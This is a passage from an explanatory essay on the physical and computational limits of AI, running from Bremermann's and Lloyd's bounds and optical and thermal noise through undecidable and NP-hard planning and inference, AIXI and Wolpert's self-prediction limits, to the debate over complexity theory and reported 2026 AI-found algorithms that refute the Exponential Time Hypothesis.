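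Nobody could use such a machine. Its contents would be about 600 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, clearing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. A signal would take billions of times longer to cross the machine than a bit would take to flip, so the machine would suit only problems that split into many independent parts.

Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Getting data in and out would be slow. Reading even 10²³ bits through a channel that carries a trillion per second would take over 3,000 years. Lloyd offers no design for this machine and says nobody may ever reach the limits.

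For comparison, Sharma estimates that all the world's AI hardware in 2024 could do between 2 × 10²¹ and 11 × 10²¹ operations per second. Even if each operation counts as 10,000 single-bit changes, Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would be around 100 trillion times faster.

### A search too large for a planet

Enormous as these numbers are, some searches exceed them. Suppose a computer with the mass of the Earth had run at Bremermann's rate ever since the planet formed, 4.5 billion years ago:

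6.0 × 10²⁴ kg × 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kg × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ s ≈ 10⁹² bits ≈ 2³⁰⁶

Suppose a problem has 400 yes/no variables, such as whether to turn on each of 400 switches, and the computer must test all 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations. Even if each test took only one bit of processing, the computer would have tested about one in 2 × 10²⁸ of them.

The exact speed limit hardly matters here. Lloyd's rate is four times Bremermann's, which would let the planet-sized computer handle only two more variables, and a million such computers would add only 20. Bremermann's example had 300 variables, which the planet-sized computer could just manage in about 80 million years.

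He concluded that speed alone would not overcome the difficulties of pattern recognition and theorem proving. Computers have since become good at both because they don't test every possibility. If each of the 400 switches affects the result independently, a program can set them one at a time in 400 steps. The count applies only to methods that test combinations one by one. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of combinations. For 400 switches that is 2²⁰⁰ steps, which the count doesn't rule out, but it would rule out the number needed for 800 switches. Whether a given problem has a more efficient method is a mathematical question.

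### What a lens cannot pass on

Measurement has limits of its own. Light spreads out when it passes through an opening, an effect called diffraction, so a lens turns every point of a scene into a small blurred disc. With light of wavelength λ, a lens of width D shows nothing of a regular pattern at distance L if the pattern repeats at intervals shorter than

λL/D

Suppose the search robot has a camera with a lens 2 millimetres wide, about the size in a phone, and looks at a large panel 30 metres down a corridor. For green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, the formula gives about 8 millimetres. If the panel has black and white stripes that repeat every 5 millimetres, its image away from the edges is an even grey, exactly the same as the image of a plain grey panel.

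No intelligence could use that part of the picture to tell the two panels apart, and a sensor with more pixels would only record the same grey in more detail. But faint stripes begin to appear if the robot drives to within 18 metres or uses a lens more than 3.3 millimetres wide.

Better reasoning helps when two scenes produce different blurs. A single point of light appears as a wide disc, but software can locate the disc's centre with an error of roughly the disc's width divided by √N, where N is the number of photons detected. With 10,000 photons, the error is about a hundredth of the width. Microscopists use this to map molecules that are normally too close together to distinguish because of diffraction. They make the molecules light up a few at a time so that the discs don't overlap. The technique works because they know that each disc comes from one molecule and can control when the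 molecules shine.

### Noise from light, heat and quantum mechanics

Photons arrive at random moments. If a pixel receives N of them on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. In a dim corridor a pixel might collect 100 photons, so its count varies by about 10%, enough to hide a coat that is 1% darker than the wall behind it. Averaging blocks of ten by ten pixels cuts the variation to 1% but makes the picture ten times coarser in each direction. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anyone who moves. Software can choose the best compromise, but it cannot recover light that the sensor did not receive.

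Heat causes a different kind of noise. The electrons in any resistor move about at random and produce a fluctuating voltage with a typical size of

V = √(4kTRB)

where R is the resistance and B is the range of frequencies that the instrument records. For a resistance of one million ohms, a range of 10,000 hertz and room temperature, this is about 13 microvolts. A steady signal of one microvolt would be invisible in a single reading. After about 170 independent readings, the noise in the average would be as small as the signal, and cooling the resistor to 3 K would cut the noise tenfold from the start. Neither remedy helps with a brief signal that the instrument has already recorded at room temperature.

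Bremermann calculated the frequency above which quantum noise exceeds thermal noise. At room temperature it is a few trillion hertz. Radio signals are below this frequency and visible light is far above it. This is why cooling the first stage of a radio receiver can help so much, while a camera in good light is limited mainly by photon noise.

The uncertainty principle sets the last of these limits. The uncertainties in an object's position and momentum, which is mass times velocity, must satisfy

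Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2

Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, if an electron's position is known to within the width of an atom, its velocity is uncertain by at least 580 kilometres per second. For a 70-kilogram person whose position is known to within a nanometre, the minimum uncertainty is less than 10⁻²⁷ metres per second. The principle therefore rules out the exact starting data that Laplace's demon would need, but it makes no difference to a robot looking for someone in a building. It could matter for large objects only where a chaotic system magnifies tiny errors.

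### What is out of reach, and how much room remains

These bounds make some tasks impossible for any software. An AI in a data centre 3,000 kilometres from a robot cannot react in less than 20 milliseconds to what the robot sees, because light needs that long for the round trip. Limited storage also prevents any machine from holding a one-to-one copy of the world, as Li argued. A satellite 500 kilometres up with a mirror 2.4 metres wide cannot photograph a newspaper on the ground clearly enough to read, because the finest pattern it can resolve is about 11 centimetres across.

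All these examples require extreme speed or detail, or assume the AI isn't allowed to get a better view. The bounds on computing don't rule out a superintelligence, and they have little bearing on most things people might want one to do.

Ordinary engineering could increase computing by much less than physics allows, but still by a large factor. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Sharma gives the world's total energy use as 2 × 10¹³ watts, 1% of which is 200 gigawatts. If AI had that much power and chips became 200 times more efficient, total AI computing would rise more than a thousandfold.

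Genewein and colleagues estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold each year as hardware improves, and that spending grows about 2.5-fold. At that combined pace, computing would increase a thousandfold in only five or six years. Chip efficiency is improving too slowly to provide its share of that increase by then, so either AI would need more than 1% of the world's energy or growth in computing would have to slow. Better algorithms could still get more out of each operation.

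## Proofs that some inference and planning cannot be computed, or takes too long

Bremermann's planet-sized computer runs out of time only if it has to test every combination. Whether a faster method exists is a mathematical question. For some prediction and planning problems, mathematicians have proved that no program can solve every case, however long it runs. For many others, correct programs exist, but all the known ones take far too long on the hardest cases.

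### The halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker, H, existed, a programmer could use it to build a program D, which takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. D then goes into an endless loop if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and no such checker can exist.

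The proof doesn't depend on a computer's speed or memory, so it applies to a superintelligence too. But it only rules out a single program that can correctly tell, for every program, whether it stops. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, and anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps.

### Plans with no deadline

In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that it is also undecidable whether a task with uncertain outcomes has any plan whose chance of success exceeds a given target, such as 90%. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that this holds even in the simplest case, where the planner observes nothing after it starts.

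Without observations, a plan is just a list of actions. A program can calculate the chance that any given list succeeds, so it could check every list of one action, then every list of two, and so on. It will eventually find a good enough list if one exists, but otherwise it will search for ever, and no general method can tell which will happen. Madani and colleagues proved this by adapting an older proof about simple machines that change state at random as they read a string of symbols, where each symbol stands for an action. POMDPs include tasks without observations as a special case, so planning for POMDPs is also undecidable.

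A deadline removes the problem, because only finitely many plans fit before it. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, removes most of it. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and rewards lose 5% of their value for each step of delay. The total reward is then at most 20, and the steps after the first 200 add less than 0.001 to it. A program can therefore ignore those later steps and still find a plan within 0.001 of the best.

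With discounting, the undecidable question is whether any plan reaches an exact threshold, according to Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, and few people would need the answer. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* says that near-optimal planning with discounting is also undecidable, which is too strong if "near-optimal" means within a fixed distance of the best.

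### The ideal learner

These planning problems assume that the planner already knows how its environment works. The ideal predictor mentioned earlier, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, has to learn that from data. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and it gives a string of data x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

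Lengths are in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. To predict the next bit, the predictor compares the weight of x followed by 0 with the weight of x followed by 1.

This method needs little data. Suppose a 1,000-bit program can generate the data, and the predictor always predicts whichever next bit has more weight. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the weight of the true program, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the data never end.

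Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an agent built on this predictor. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce observations and rewards. At each step, AIXI weights the programs that fit its history so far and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose well later. It tries something new when the information is likely to raise later rewards, without a separate rule for exploring. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, stress that AIXI, like the predictor, is the best only on average. Another agent may do better in a particular environment.

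No program can calculate M(x) exactly, because that requires knowing which programs ever produce x. Some run for a very long time without any output, and deciding whether they will eventually produce x is a version of the halting problem. A computer can run many programs for a limited time and add up the weights of those that have produced x so far. With more time the total rises towards M(x), but no general method shows how much is still missing. The halting problem also prevents AIXI from being computed exactly.

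Researchers have made computable versions, for example by giving less weight to slow programs, but these remain impractical. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text may approximate the same ideal, although they consider the theory incomplete. They also mention that AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses, because it is not computable, so it cannot represent a world that it is part of. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this.

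People cannot calculate M(x) either, so we can infer little from the result about how far AI could surpass them. The ideal matters more as a bound on how much any learner could get from its data.

### Predicting a universe from inside it

A predictor that is part of the world it predicts faces a limit that even unlimited computing power would not remove. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an inference device broadly, as a pair of functions of u, a complete history of the universe. X(u) gives the device's setup, including the question, and Y(u) gives its yes-or-no answer. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?"

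For every device, there is a yes/no question whose answer it cannot infer. The proof is to ask the device whether its answer to this same question will be "no". If it answers "yes", the correct answer was "no", and if it answers "no", the correct answer was "yes".

Wolpert also turns this into a question about the future. In some possible states of the universe at 11 o'clock, a computer's screen shows "yes", and the laws of physics determine what each of those states becomes by noon. Before 11, someone asks the computer whether the universe at noon will be in a state other than those noon states. Whatever the screen shows at 11 will be wrong, even if the correct answer was loaded into the computer beforehand. The theorem holds however the device works, so it covers even an imaginary machine that could solve the halting problem.

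A second machine may be able to answer the question that the first cannot, but two machines cannot always predict each other. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* gives the example of Bob, who must say whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice, who must say whether Bob will not answer yes. They cannot both be right, because Bob is right only if their answers match and Alice is right only if they differ. In any group of machines that people can set up independently of one another, at most one can infer the conclusions of all the rest.

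Wolpert says that these limits are often irrelevant, because for any single quantity there is some possible device that can infer it. They matter in practice when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. If the missing person in the building can read the robot's predictions and always does the opposite, the robot cannot publish a correct prediction, although it could write one down and keep it hidden. Wolpert rejects the stronger claim that a forecast can never account for its own effects, since control engineers routinely do this.

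In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) argues that no AI can work out, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead its predictions will stay accurate. It would have to check its errors from every starting state and at every future time, which Ganguly compares to the halting problem. The paper only sketches a proof and doesn't show how to translate one problem into the other, so the claim is plausible but not proven. In practice, forecasters can estimate how far ahead their forecasts are reliable by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

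### Why exact beliefs become too large

Most real tasks have deadlines and don't require a machine to predict itself. The obstacle in these tasks is the time and memory that computation takes. To hold an exact belief about 40 yes/no facts, a system needs a probability for each of the 2⁴⁰ (about 10¹²) combinations. At four bytes each, these probabilities take up 4.4 terabytes, which fits on one large disk. With 300 facts, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

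A Bayesian network avoids storing a probability for every complete combination of facts. For each fact, it lists only the few others that directly influence it, called its parents, and gives the fact's probability for each combination of their values. If each of the 300 facts has at most three parents, the network needs no more than 2,400 numbers. Multiplying the matching entries, one for each fact, gives the probability of any complete combination.

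Storage is then easy, but answering questions may still be hard. Someone might want the probability that a patient has a disease, given six test results. The obvious method adds up the probabilities of every combination of facts that matches the results, which takes up to 2³⁰⁰ steps. If the facts form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, a program can work along the chain in a few hundred short sums. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (2022) notes that several classes of network allow such savings.

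In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that a network can encode any satisfiability problem, which asks whether some set of yes/no choices meets a list of conditions such as "A or not B". The network represents each choice as a fair coin toss and includes a final variable that is true only if the choices meet every condition. The probability that this variable is true is above zero exactly when the problem has a solution. A fast method for exact inference would therefore make it possible to quickly solve every satisfiability problem, and every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

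### Approximate answers can be just as hard

Most people need only an approximate probability, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing even a rough approximation in a Bayesian network is NP-hard.

Suppose that a program could always estimate a probability to within 0.49. To solve a satisfiability problem, it would assume that the problem's conditions hold and estimate the probability that the first choice is yes. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has yes there. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below one, so some solution has no there. The program would fix that choice and repeat for the next one. After 300 estimates, one for each choice, it would check whether the result meets the conditions. If it does, the program has found a solution, and if it doesn't, there is none. Guaranteeing an error of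 at most 0.49, which is almost useless for estimating a probability, would therefore be enough to solve the hardest problems of this kind.

Randomness doesn't restore the guarantee either, as Huggins explains, unless randomized programs can quickly solve all such problems, which experts doubt. But it helps in many ordinary cases. A computer can simulate the network 10,000 times and count how often a fact turns out true, which usually gives its probability to within about one percentage point. Rare evidence requires many more simulations. If the test results occur in only one simulation in a billion, the computer needs about ten trillion simulations to collect 10,000 that match.

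Dagum and Luby later found a randomized method that is fast if a network has no extreme probabilities. Whether probabilities are extreme depends on the ratio between each fact's highest and lowest probability across all combinations of its parents' values. An alarm that sounds 90% of the time when there is smoke and 1% of the time when there isn't has a ratio of 90, which is low enough. A logical rule that is always true in one case and never in another has no finite ratio, and such rules make it possible to encode satisfiability problems. A noisy world can therefore be easier to reason about than one full of strict rules.

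### Planning with a deadline

Planning is comparatively easy if the planner always sees the true state. It can work backwards from the last step, finding the best action in each state. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives a running time that grows with the fourth power of the problem's size. With 100 states, 100 actions and 100 steps, that is about 100 million operations, which a laptop finishes almost at once.

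With partial observation, a planner may need its entire history of moves and sensor readings to choose the best next move. Suppose a robot in a building with 20 rooms has four possible moves at each step, and a sensor then reports one of the 20 rooms, sometimes wrongly. After 20 steps there are 80²⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁸, and the best next move could be different in each.

The robot can replace the history with a belief, but there are also many possible beliefs. If it rounds each room's probability to a multiple of 10%, it has about 20 million beliefs to plan for, or 43 trillion if there are 100 rooms. Dobson and colleagues call the problem of too many histories the curse of history, and the problem of too many beliefs the curse of dimensionality.

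Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete. This means that it is PSPACE-hard and that a computer with a modest amount of memory can solve it, given enough time. Nobody has proved that such problems require exponential time, though almost everyone in the field expects that they do. However, finding the best joint plan for a team of robots that cannot pool what they see provably takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

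Accepting a simpler or less-than-optimal plan doesn't necessarily make planning easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that the problem remains hard if the planner considers only plans with a short description. Even finding the best plan that uses only the latest observation is NP-hard, and Golowich and colleagues note that this plan may be far worse than one with memory. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, no fast algorithm can guarantee a plan close to the best for several kinds of POMDP, unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false.

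### Do these results hold AI back?

Some writers infer from such results that superhuman AI would achieve little more than people do. They argue that important tasks are NP-hard or worse, so even a much better system could solve only slightly larger cases, earn slightly larger rewards and make little difference in the long run. Ramez Naam, for example, argues that designing better minds probably gets disproportionately harder, which would prevent a runaway improvement in AI. Gwern Branwen replies in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* that nearly every step of this argument is doubtful.

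A proof that a problem is hard in the worst case doesn't show that typical cases are hard. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, and the number of possible routes grows faster than exponentially with the number of cities. Yet researchers have found a route through 85,900 cities and proved that it is the shortest. Programs for satisfiability problems routinely handle cases with millions of variables, because practical problems have structure that a program can exploit.

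Approximation often works well even where nobody can guarantee that it will work in every case. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. This is consistent with Dagum and Luby's theorem, which concerns a different problem and rules out only a fast method that works for every network.

An AI can also change the problem to an easier one. A warehouse owner can put barcodes on the floor so robots always know where they are, and a self-driving car can carry a laser scanner to measure distances that are hard to judge from images. For the robot in the building, better sensors would bring the POMDP closer to the easy kind of planning problem. This is probably the most important of Gwern's points for an AI that acts in the world, though somebody has to pay for the barcodes and have permission to install them.

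Gwern is less convincing on constant factors, the differences in speed that complexity theory ignores. Faster hardware and more careful programming can make one system thousands of times faster than another with the same method, and Gwern argues that this could let it handle problems twice or ten times as large. Whether it does depends on how the cost grows:

| Cost of a problem of size n | What 1,000 times more computing allows |
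|---|---|
| n² | Problems 32 times as large |
| n³ | Problems 10 times as large |
| 2ⁿ | 10 more variables |

If the computation required doubles with each added variable, the sceptics are right that faster computing helps little. As Genewein and colleagues also say, good heuristics matter much more than extra computing for NP-hard problems.

Small advantages can have large effects. Gwern compares the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94% of games, and therefore about 99.8% of five-game matches. Small differences in accuracy also compound over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 500-step task without error in under 1% of attempts, while one that gets 99.9% right succeeds in 61%. But a forecaster who is slightly better than all rivals may win every contest and still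 be unable to predict whether it will rain in three weeks.

Gwern needs only one of these replies to succeed, because the sceptics' argument depends on every step. Together they defeat the claim that complexity theory keeps AI near human level. They don't show that any particular task is easy. Cryptographers, for example, deliberately choose problems whose typical cases are hard, and an almost correct key decrypts nothing. But as Gwern points out, spies usually steal the key or bug the computer instead of solving the mathematical problem.

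### Protein structures

Naam used protein folding as an example of an exponentially difficult problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in simplified mathematical models. In 2020, however, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test with accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements.

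The theorem is still true, but biologists didn't need to solve the problem it describes. Proteins in living things must fold reliably, and many do so within seconds, so evolution has already removed the cases that would take too long. AlphaFold predicts an approximate shape from patterns in known structures and in the sequences of related proteins, rather than searching for the lowest energy. Three of Gwern's points apply here: typical cases can be easier than the worst case, an approximate answer can be enough, and a hard problem can be replaced with an easier one.

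AlphaFold's success depended on decades of laboratory data, and its predictions are less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. Whether it is a good model for other hard problems depends on whether they have similar regularities and whether anyone has the records needed to learn them.

### When sensors make planning easier

Researchers have proved that some cases of planning are easier. Golowich and colleagues noticed that the simpler of the 1987 hardness proofs uses tasks in which the planner observes nothing. They asked what happens if observations are always at least somewhat informative, so that any two clearly different beliefs lead to clearly different sensor readings. One example is a sensor that reports the correct room half the time and a random room otherwise.

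With such a sensor, old information soon stops mattering. If two robots start with different beliefs but receive the same readings, their beliefs will, on average, converge exponentially fast. A planner can therefore ignore all but the recent history and still get close to the best result. This takes quasipolynomial time, which grows roughly like n^(log n). For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. Golowich and colleagues also proved that no method could do much better, but their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI models produced candidate refutations of that hypothesis in 2026.

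Dobson and colleagues get a similar running time from a weaker condition. They require only that some rule for guessing the state from the latest reading be right with at least a fixed probability ρ, whatever the true state is. With the half-random sensor and 20 rooms, the robot can guess the room that the sensor reports, so ρ is 0.525. The chance that ten guesses in a row are wrong is about 1 in 1,700.

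If the robot knew which guess was right, it could forget everything before that guess. Because it doesn't know, it keeps a probability for how many steps ago the last correct guess was, along with the actions and readings since then. That summary is small enough to plan with. A designer can quickly calculate the best ρ for a given sensor, but checking exactly how well a sensor meets the condition of Golowich and colleagues is NP-hard.

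These theorems have limited practical use. For the half-random sensor, 20 rooms, four moves, 20 steps and a permitted loss of 0.1, the formula in Dobson and colleagues gives more than 10⁵⁵ operations if all its unspecified constants equal 1. Checking all 10³⁸ histories would be faster. The guaranteed method is faster than checking every history only for longer tasks, which are even less feasible. Actual robots run planners that sample a few thousand possible futures, without such a guarantee.

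The condition also fails for sensors that detect only a small part of the state. However good the guessing rule is, ρ cannot exceed the number of possible readings divided by the number of states. Ten people in 20 rooms can be in about ten trillion arrangements, so a sensor with 1,000 possible readings has a ρ of at most one in ten billion, and the running time becomes extremely long. Poor sensors therefore limit the robot's information and also remove the guarantee that it can plan efficiently with the information it has.

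### A claimed proof about human-like AI

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) imagined an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as needed, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer must find a program of limited size that behaves like a human noticeably more often than random guessing would. They used complexity theory to prove that no method can do this in a feasible time, unless randomized programs can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. They concluded that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, and that present systems are at best decoys.

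In his reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy points out that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that learning is hard if situations and behaviours can follow any pattern at all, including patterns constructed to hide the answer to a satisfiability problem. Human behaviour follows particular patterns, and nobody has shown that these are among the hard ones. To repair the proof, someone would need to define "human-like" in precise mathematical terms and account for real learning systems favouring some patterns over others, which may suit human data.

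Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. The original proof requires only a small improvement on guessing, which language models clearly achieve when they predict what people write. That alone doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how the required computation grows as situations become more complex. But it suggests that human behaviour is much easier to learn than the worst case, just as natural proteins are easier to predict than arbitrary chains.

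## Hardness assumptions that AI refuted in 2026

When computer scientists say that a problem needs a certain amount of time, they have rarely proved it. As Chukhin (2026) explains in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, such proofs are far away. Any program that takes T steps has an equivalent circuit with roughly T log T logic gates, so a proof that a problem needs a huge circuit would also show that it needs a lot of time. But for problems whose solutions are quick to check, nobody has proved even that the number of gates must grow faster than linearly with the size of the input.

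Researchers therefore pick a problem whose known methods have barely improved in decades, assume that those methods are close to the best possible, and use reductions to draw conclusions about other problems. A reduction translates every case of problem A into a case of problem B. If the translation is fast and A is slow to solve, B must be slow too, because a fast method for B would also solve A quickly. In October and November 2026, AI models refuted several of the main assumptions of this kind.

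### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the satisfiability problem with short conditions. Each variable is true or false, and each condition, called a clause, joins at most three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Here is a small formula with four clauses:

(A or B or C), (not A or B), (not B or C), (not A or not C)

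If A is true, the second clause forces B to be true, the third then forces C to be true, and the fourth fails. So A must be false. C must be true, because otherwise B would have to be false too and the first clause would fail. B can be true or false, so two of the eight assignments work. Adding the clause "not C" would leave none.

Trying every assignment to the n variables of a 3-SAT formula takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Researchers had found faster methods, but their running time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this growth is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that for some constant ε above zero, no program can solve every 3-SAT formula in time 2^(εn). If ε were 0.1, every ten additional variables would roughly double the running time.

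An OpenAI model found a refutation on 16 October 2026. The company checked it the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, and published it on 26 October, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. A few hours later Anthropic announced that its own model had reached almost the same result, also on 16 October, as GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports. Both algorithms count the assignments that satisfy a formula, which also settles whether there are any, in time

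2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O stands for an unstated constant factor, but whatever its value, the exponent eventually falls below εn for every ε > 0, which contradicts the hypothesis. Relative to n, the exponent falls very slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the exponent is 0.71n for a million variables and still 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰ variables. The same algorithms refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which no algorithm is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments when the formula's clauses are long enough.

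### How the new algorithms work

Suppose a formula has 100 variables in two groups of 50, and no clause contains variables from both groups. A program can count the satisfying assignments for each group separately and multiply the results, which means checking 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't separate like this, because their clauses connect all the variables.

Dias and Lima (2026) explain in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* that OpenAI's algorithm gets round this by embedding the formula in a family of related calculations. A number T selects the calculation, and at T = 0 the result is the required count. At certain other values of T, the calculation separates into small groups, which makes it easy. The result is a polynomial in T, so the program can work out the polynomial from the easy values and use it to find the result at T = 0, where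 direct calculation would be hard.

The example has two clauses, "A or B" and "B or C". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both: the four in which B is true, and the one in which only A and C are true. To get this number by arithmetic, a program scores each clause 1 if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if not, multiplies the two scores, and adds the products over all eight assignments.

Replacing B in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)B + TC changes the total to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause is "C or C", which doesn't involve B, so the program can handle A and B separately from C. It finds three satisfying assignments for the first group and one for the second, giving a total of 3 × 1 = 3. The line has slope −2, so moving back from T = 1 to T = 0 raises the total from 3 to 5, the correct count.

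In a large formula, no single value of T cuts every connection. The program therefore has the groups share a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true, and tries every combination of their possible values. It also needs the curve's slope and higher rates of change, which are slow to compute because they involve several groups at once. Smaller groups need more summaries, and using fewer summaries means calculating more rates of change. The hardest part of the proof is keeping the total running time well below 2ⁿ.

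*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes an algorithm that first turns a 3-SAT formula into a network of tables. The algorithm then rewrites the links between tables as a sum of simpler networks, merges groups of tables, and repeats these two steps on the smaller network that results.

### The sizes at which they would win

A running time with an unstated constant does not bound the time needed for any particular formula. Majdoddin therefore calculated crossover points, the sizes at which the proven running time becomes better than that of the best earlier methods, and then improved Anthropic's algorithm to lower them.

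| Formulas | Crossover for the original algorithm | After the improvements |
|---|---|---|
| As many clauses as variables | 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses | about 2⁴²⁰ clauses |
| Any 3-SAT formula | about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables | about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |

The smallest crossover in the table, 2⁴²⁰, is about 3 × 10¹²⁶. Even in this easiest setting, a formula would need more than 10⁴⁶ clauses for every atom in the observable universe before the new algorithm was worth using. The crossover for general formulas has 2.6 billion digits.

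Further tuning will not close the gap. Majdoddin defined a class of methods that contains Anthropic's algorithm and all its known variants, and showed that none of them can be better for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ (10¹⁸⁰⁶) variables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside this class, but its crossover is even higher, at an estimated 2^(4.4 × 10¹⁰) clauses in the easiest setting. Below about 2^(10¹⁰) variables, its main version tries every assignment. A different kind of method might have a much lower crossover, but nobody has found one. Existing solvers are still the best choice for any formula that fits in a computer.

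### An older assumption that survives

In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis proposed nine years later. It states that for every constant ε above zero, no program can solve all satisfiability problems of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, points out that this rules out an exponent such as L^0.99 but allows L/log L. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of L, so they don't contradict the hypothesis.

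Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* how to rebuild older results on the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses into a case of another problem, with size about s^b. If the hypothesis is true, no program can solve every case of that problem of size N in time 2^(N^(1/b − ε)). Most published reductions carry over unchanged, but the exponent in the conclusion is very slightly smaller.

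| Problem | Exponent that had to grow at least this fast under the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Exponent ruled out under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, for any ε above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Colour n linked points with three colours so that linked points differ | n | n^(1 − ε) |
| Find the shortest tour of n points on a plane | √n | n^(1/2 − ε) |
| Choose one point from each row of a k-by-k grid so that all the chosen points are linked | k log k | k^(1 − ε) |

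Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the exponent for the grid problem could be k rather than k log k, so a faster method that the stronger assumption had excluded remains possible. Stefan Szeider has proposed a separate hypothesis that the grid problem needs k log k, which would restore several older results, and Molter recovers others from a standard assumption about finding groups of linked points. There is also no longer a proof of Golowich and colleagues' limit on how fast a program can plan with informative sensors, although a slightly weaker version may follow from the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

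This outcome is much milder than some researchers first feared. Daniel Lokshtanov, who works on such bounds, said around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

A few conclusions turned out to be false. Cluster Editing asks whether adding or removing at most k links can split a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen had conjectured that a program could solve this in a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k. Other researchers then proved that the Exponential Time Hypothesis rules this out. After the hypothesis was refuted, Firbas and Sorge (2026) proved the conjecture in *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time*. But a constant in their method is larger than 2⁶⁰⁰⁰, so they say it cannot compete with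 existing programs on networks of practical size.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

Two other assumptions concerned problems that computers solve every day. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Researchers had assumed that no program could reduce either exponent.

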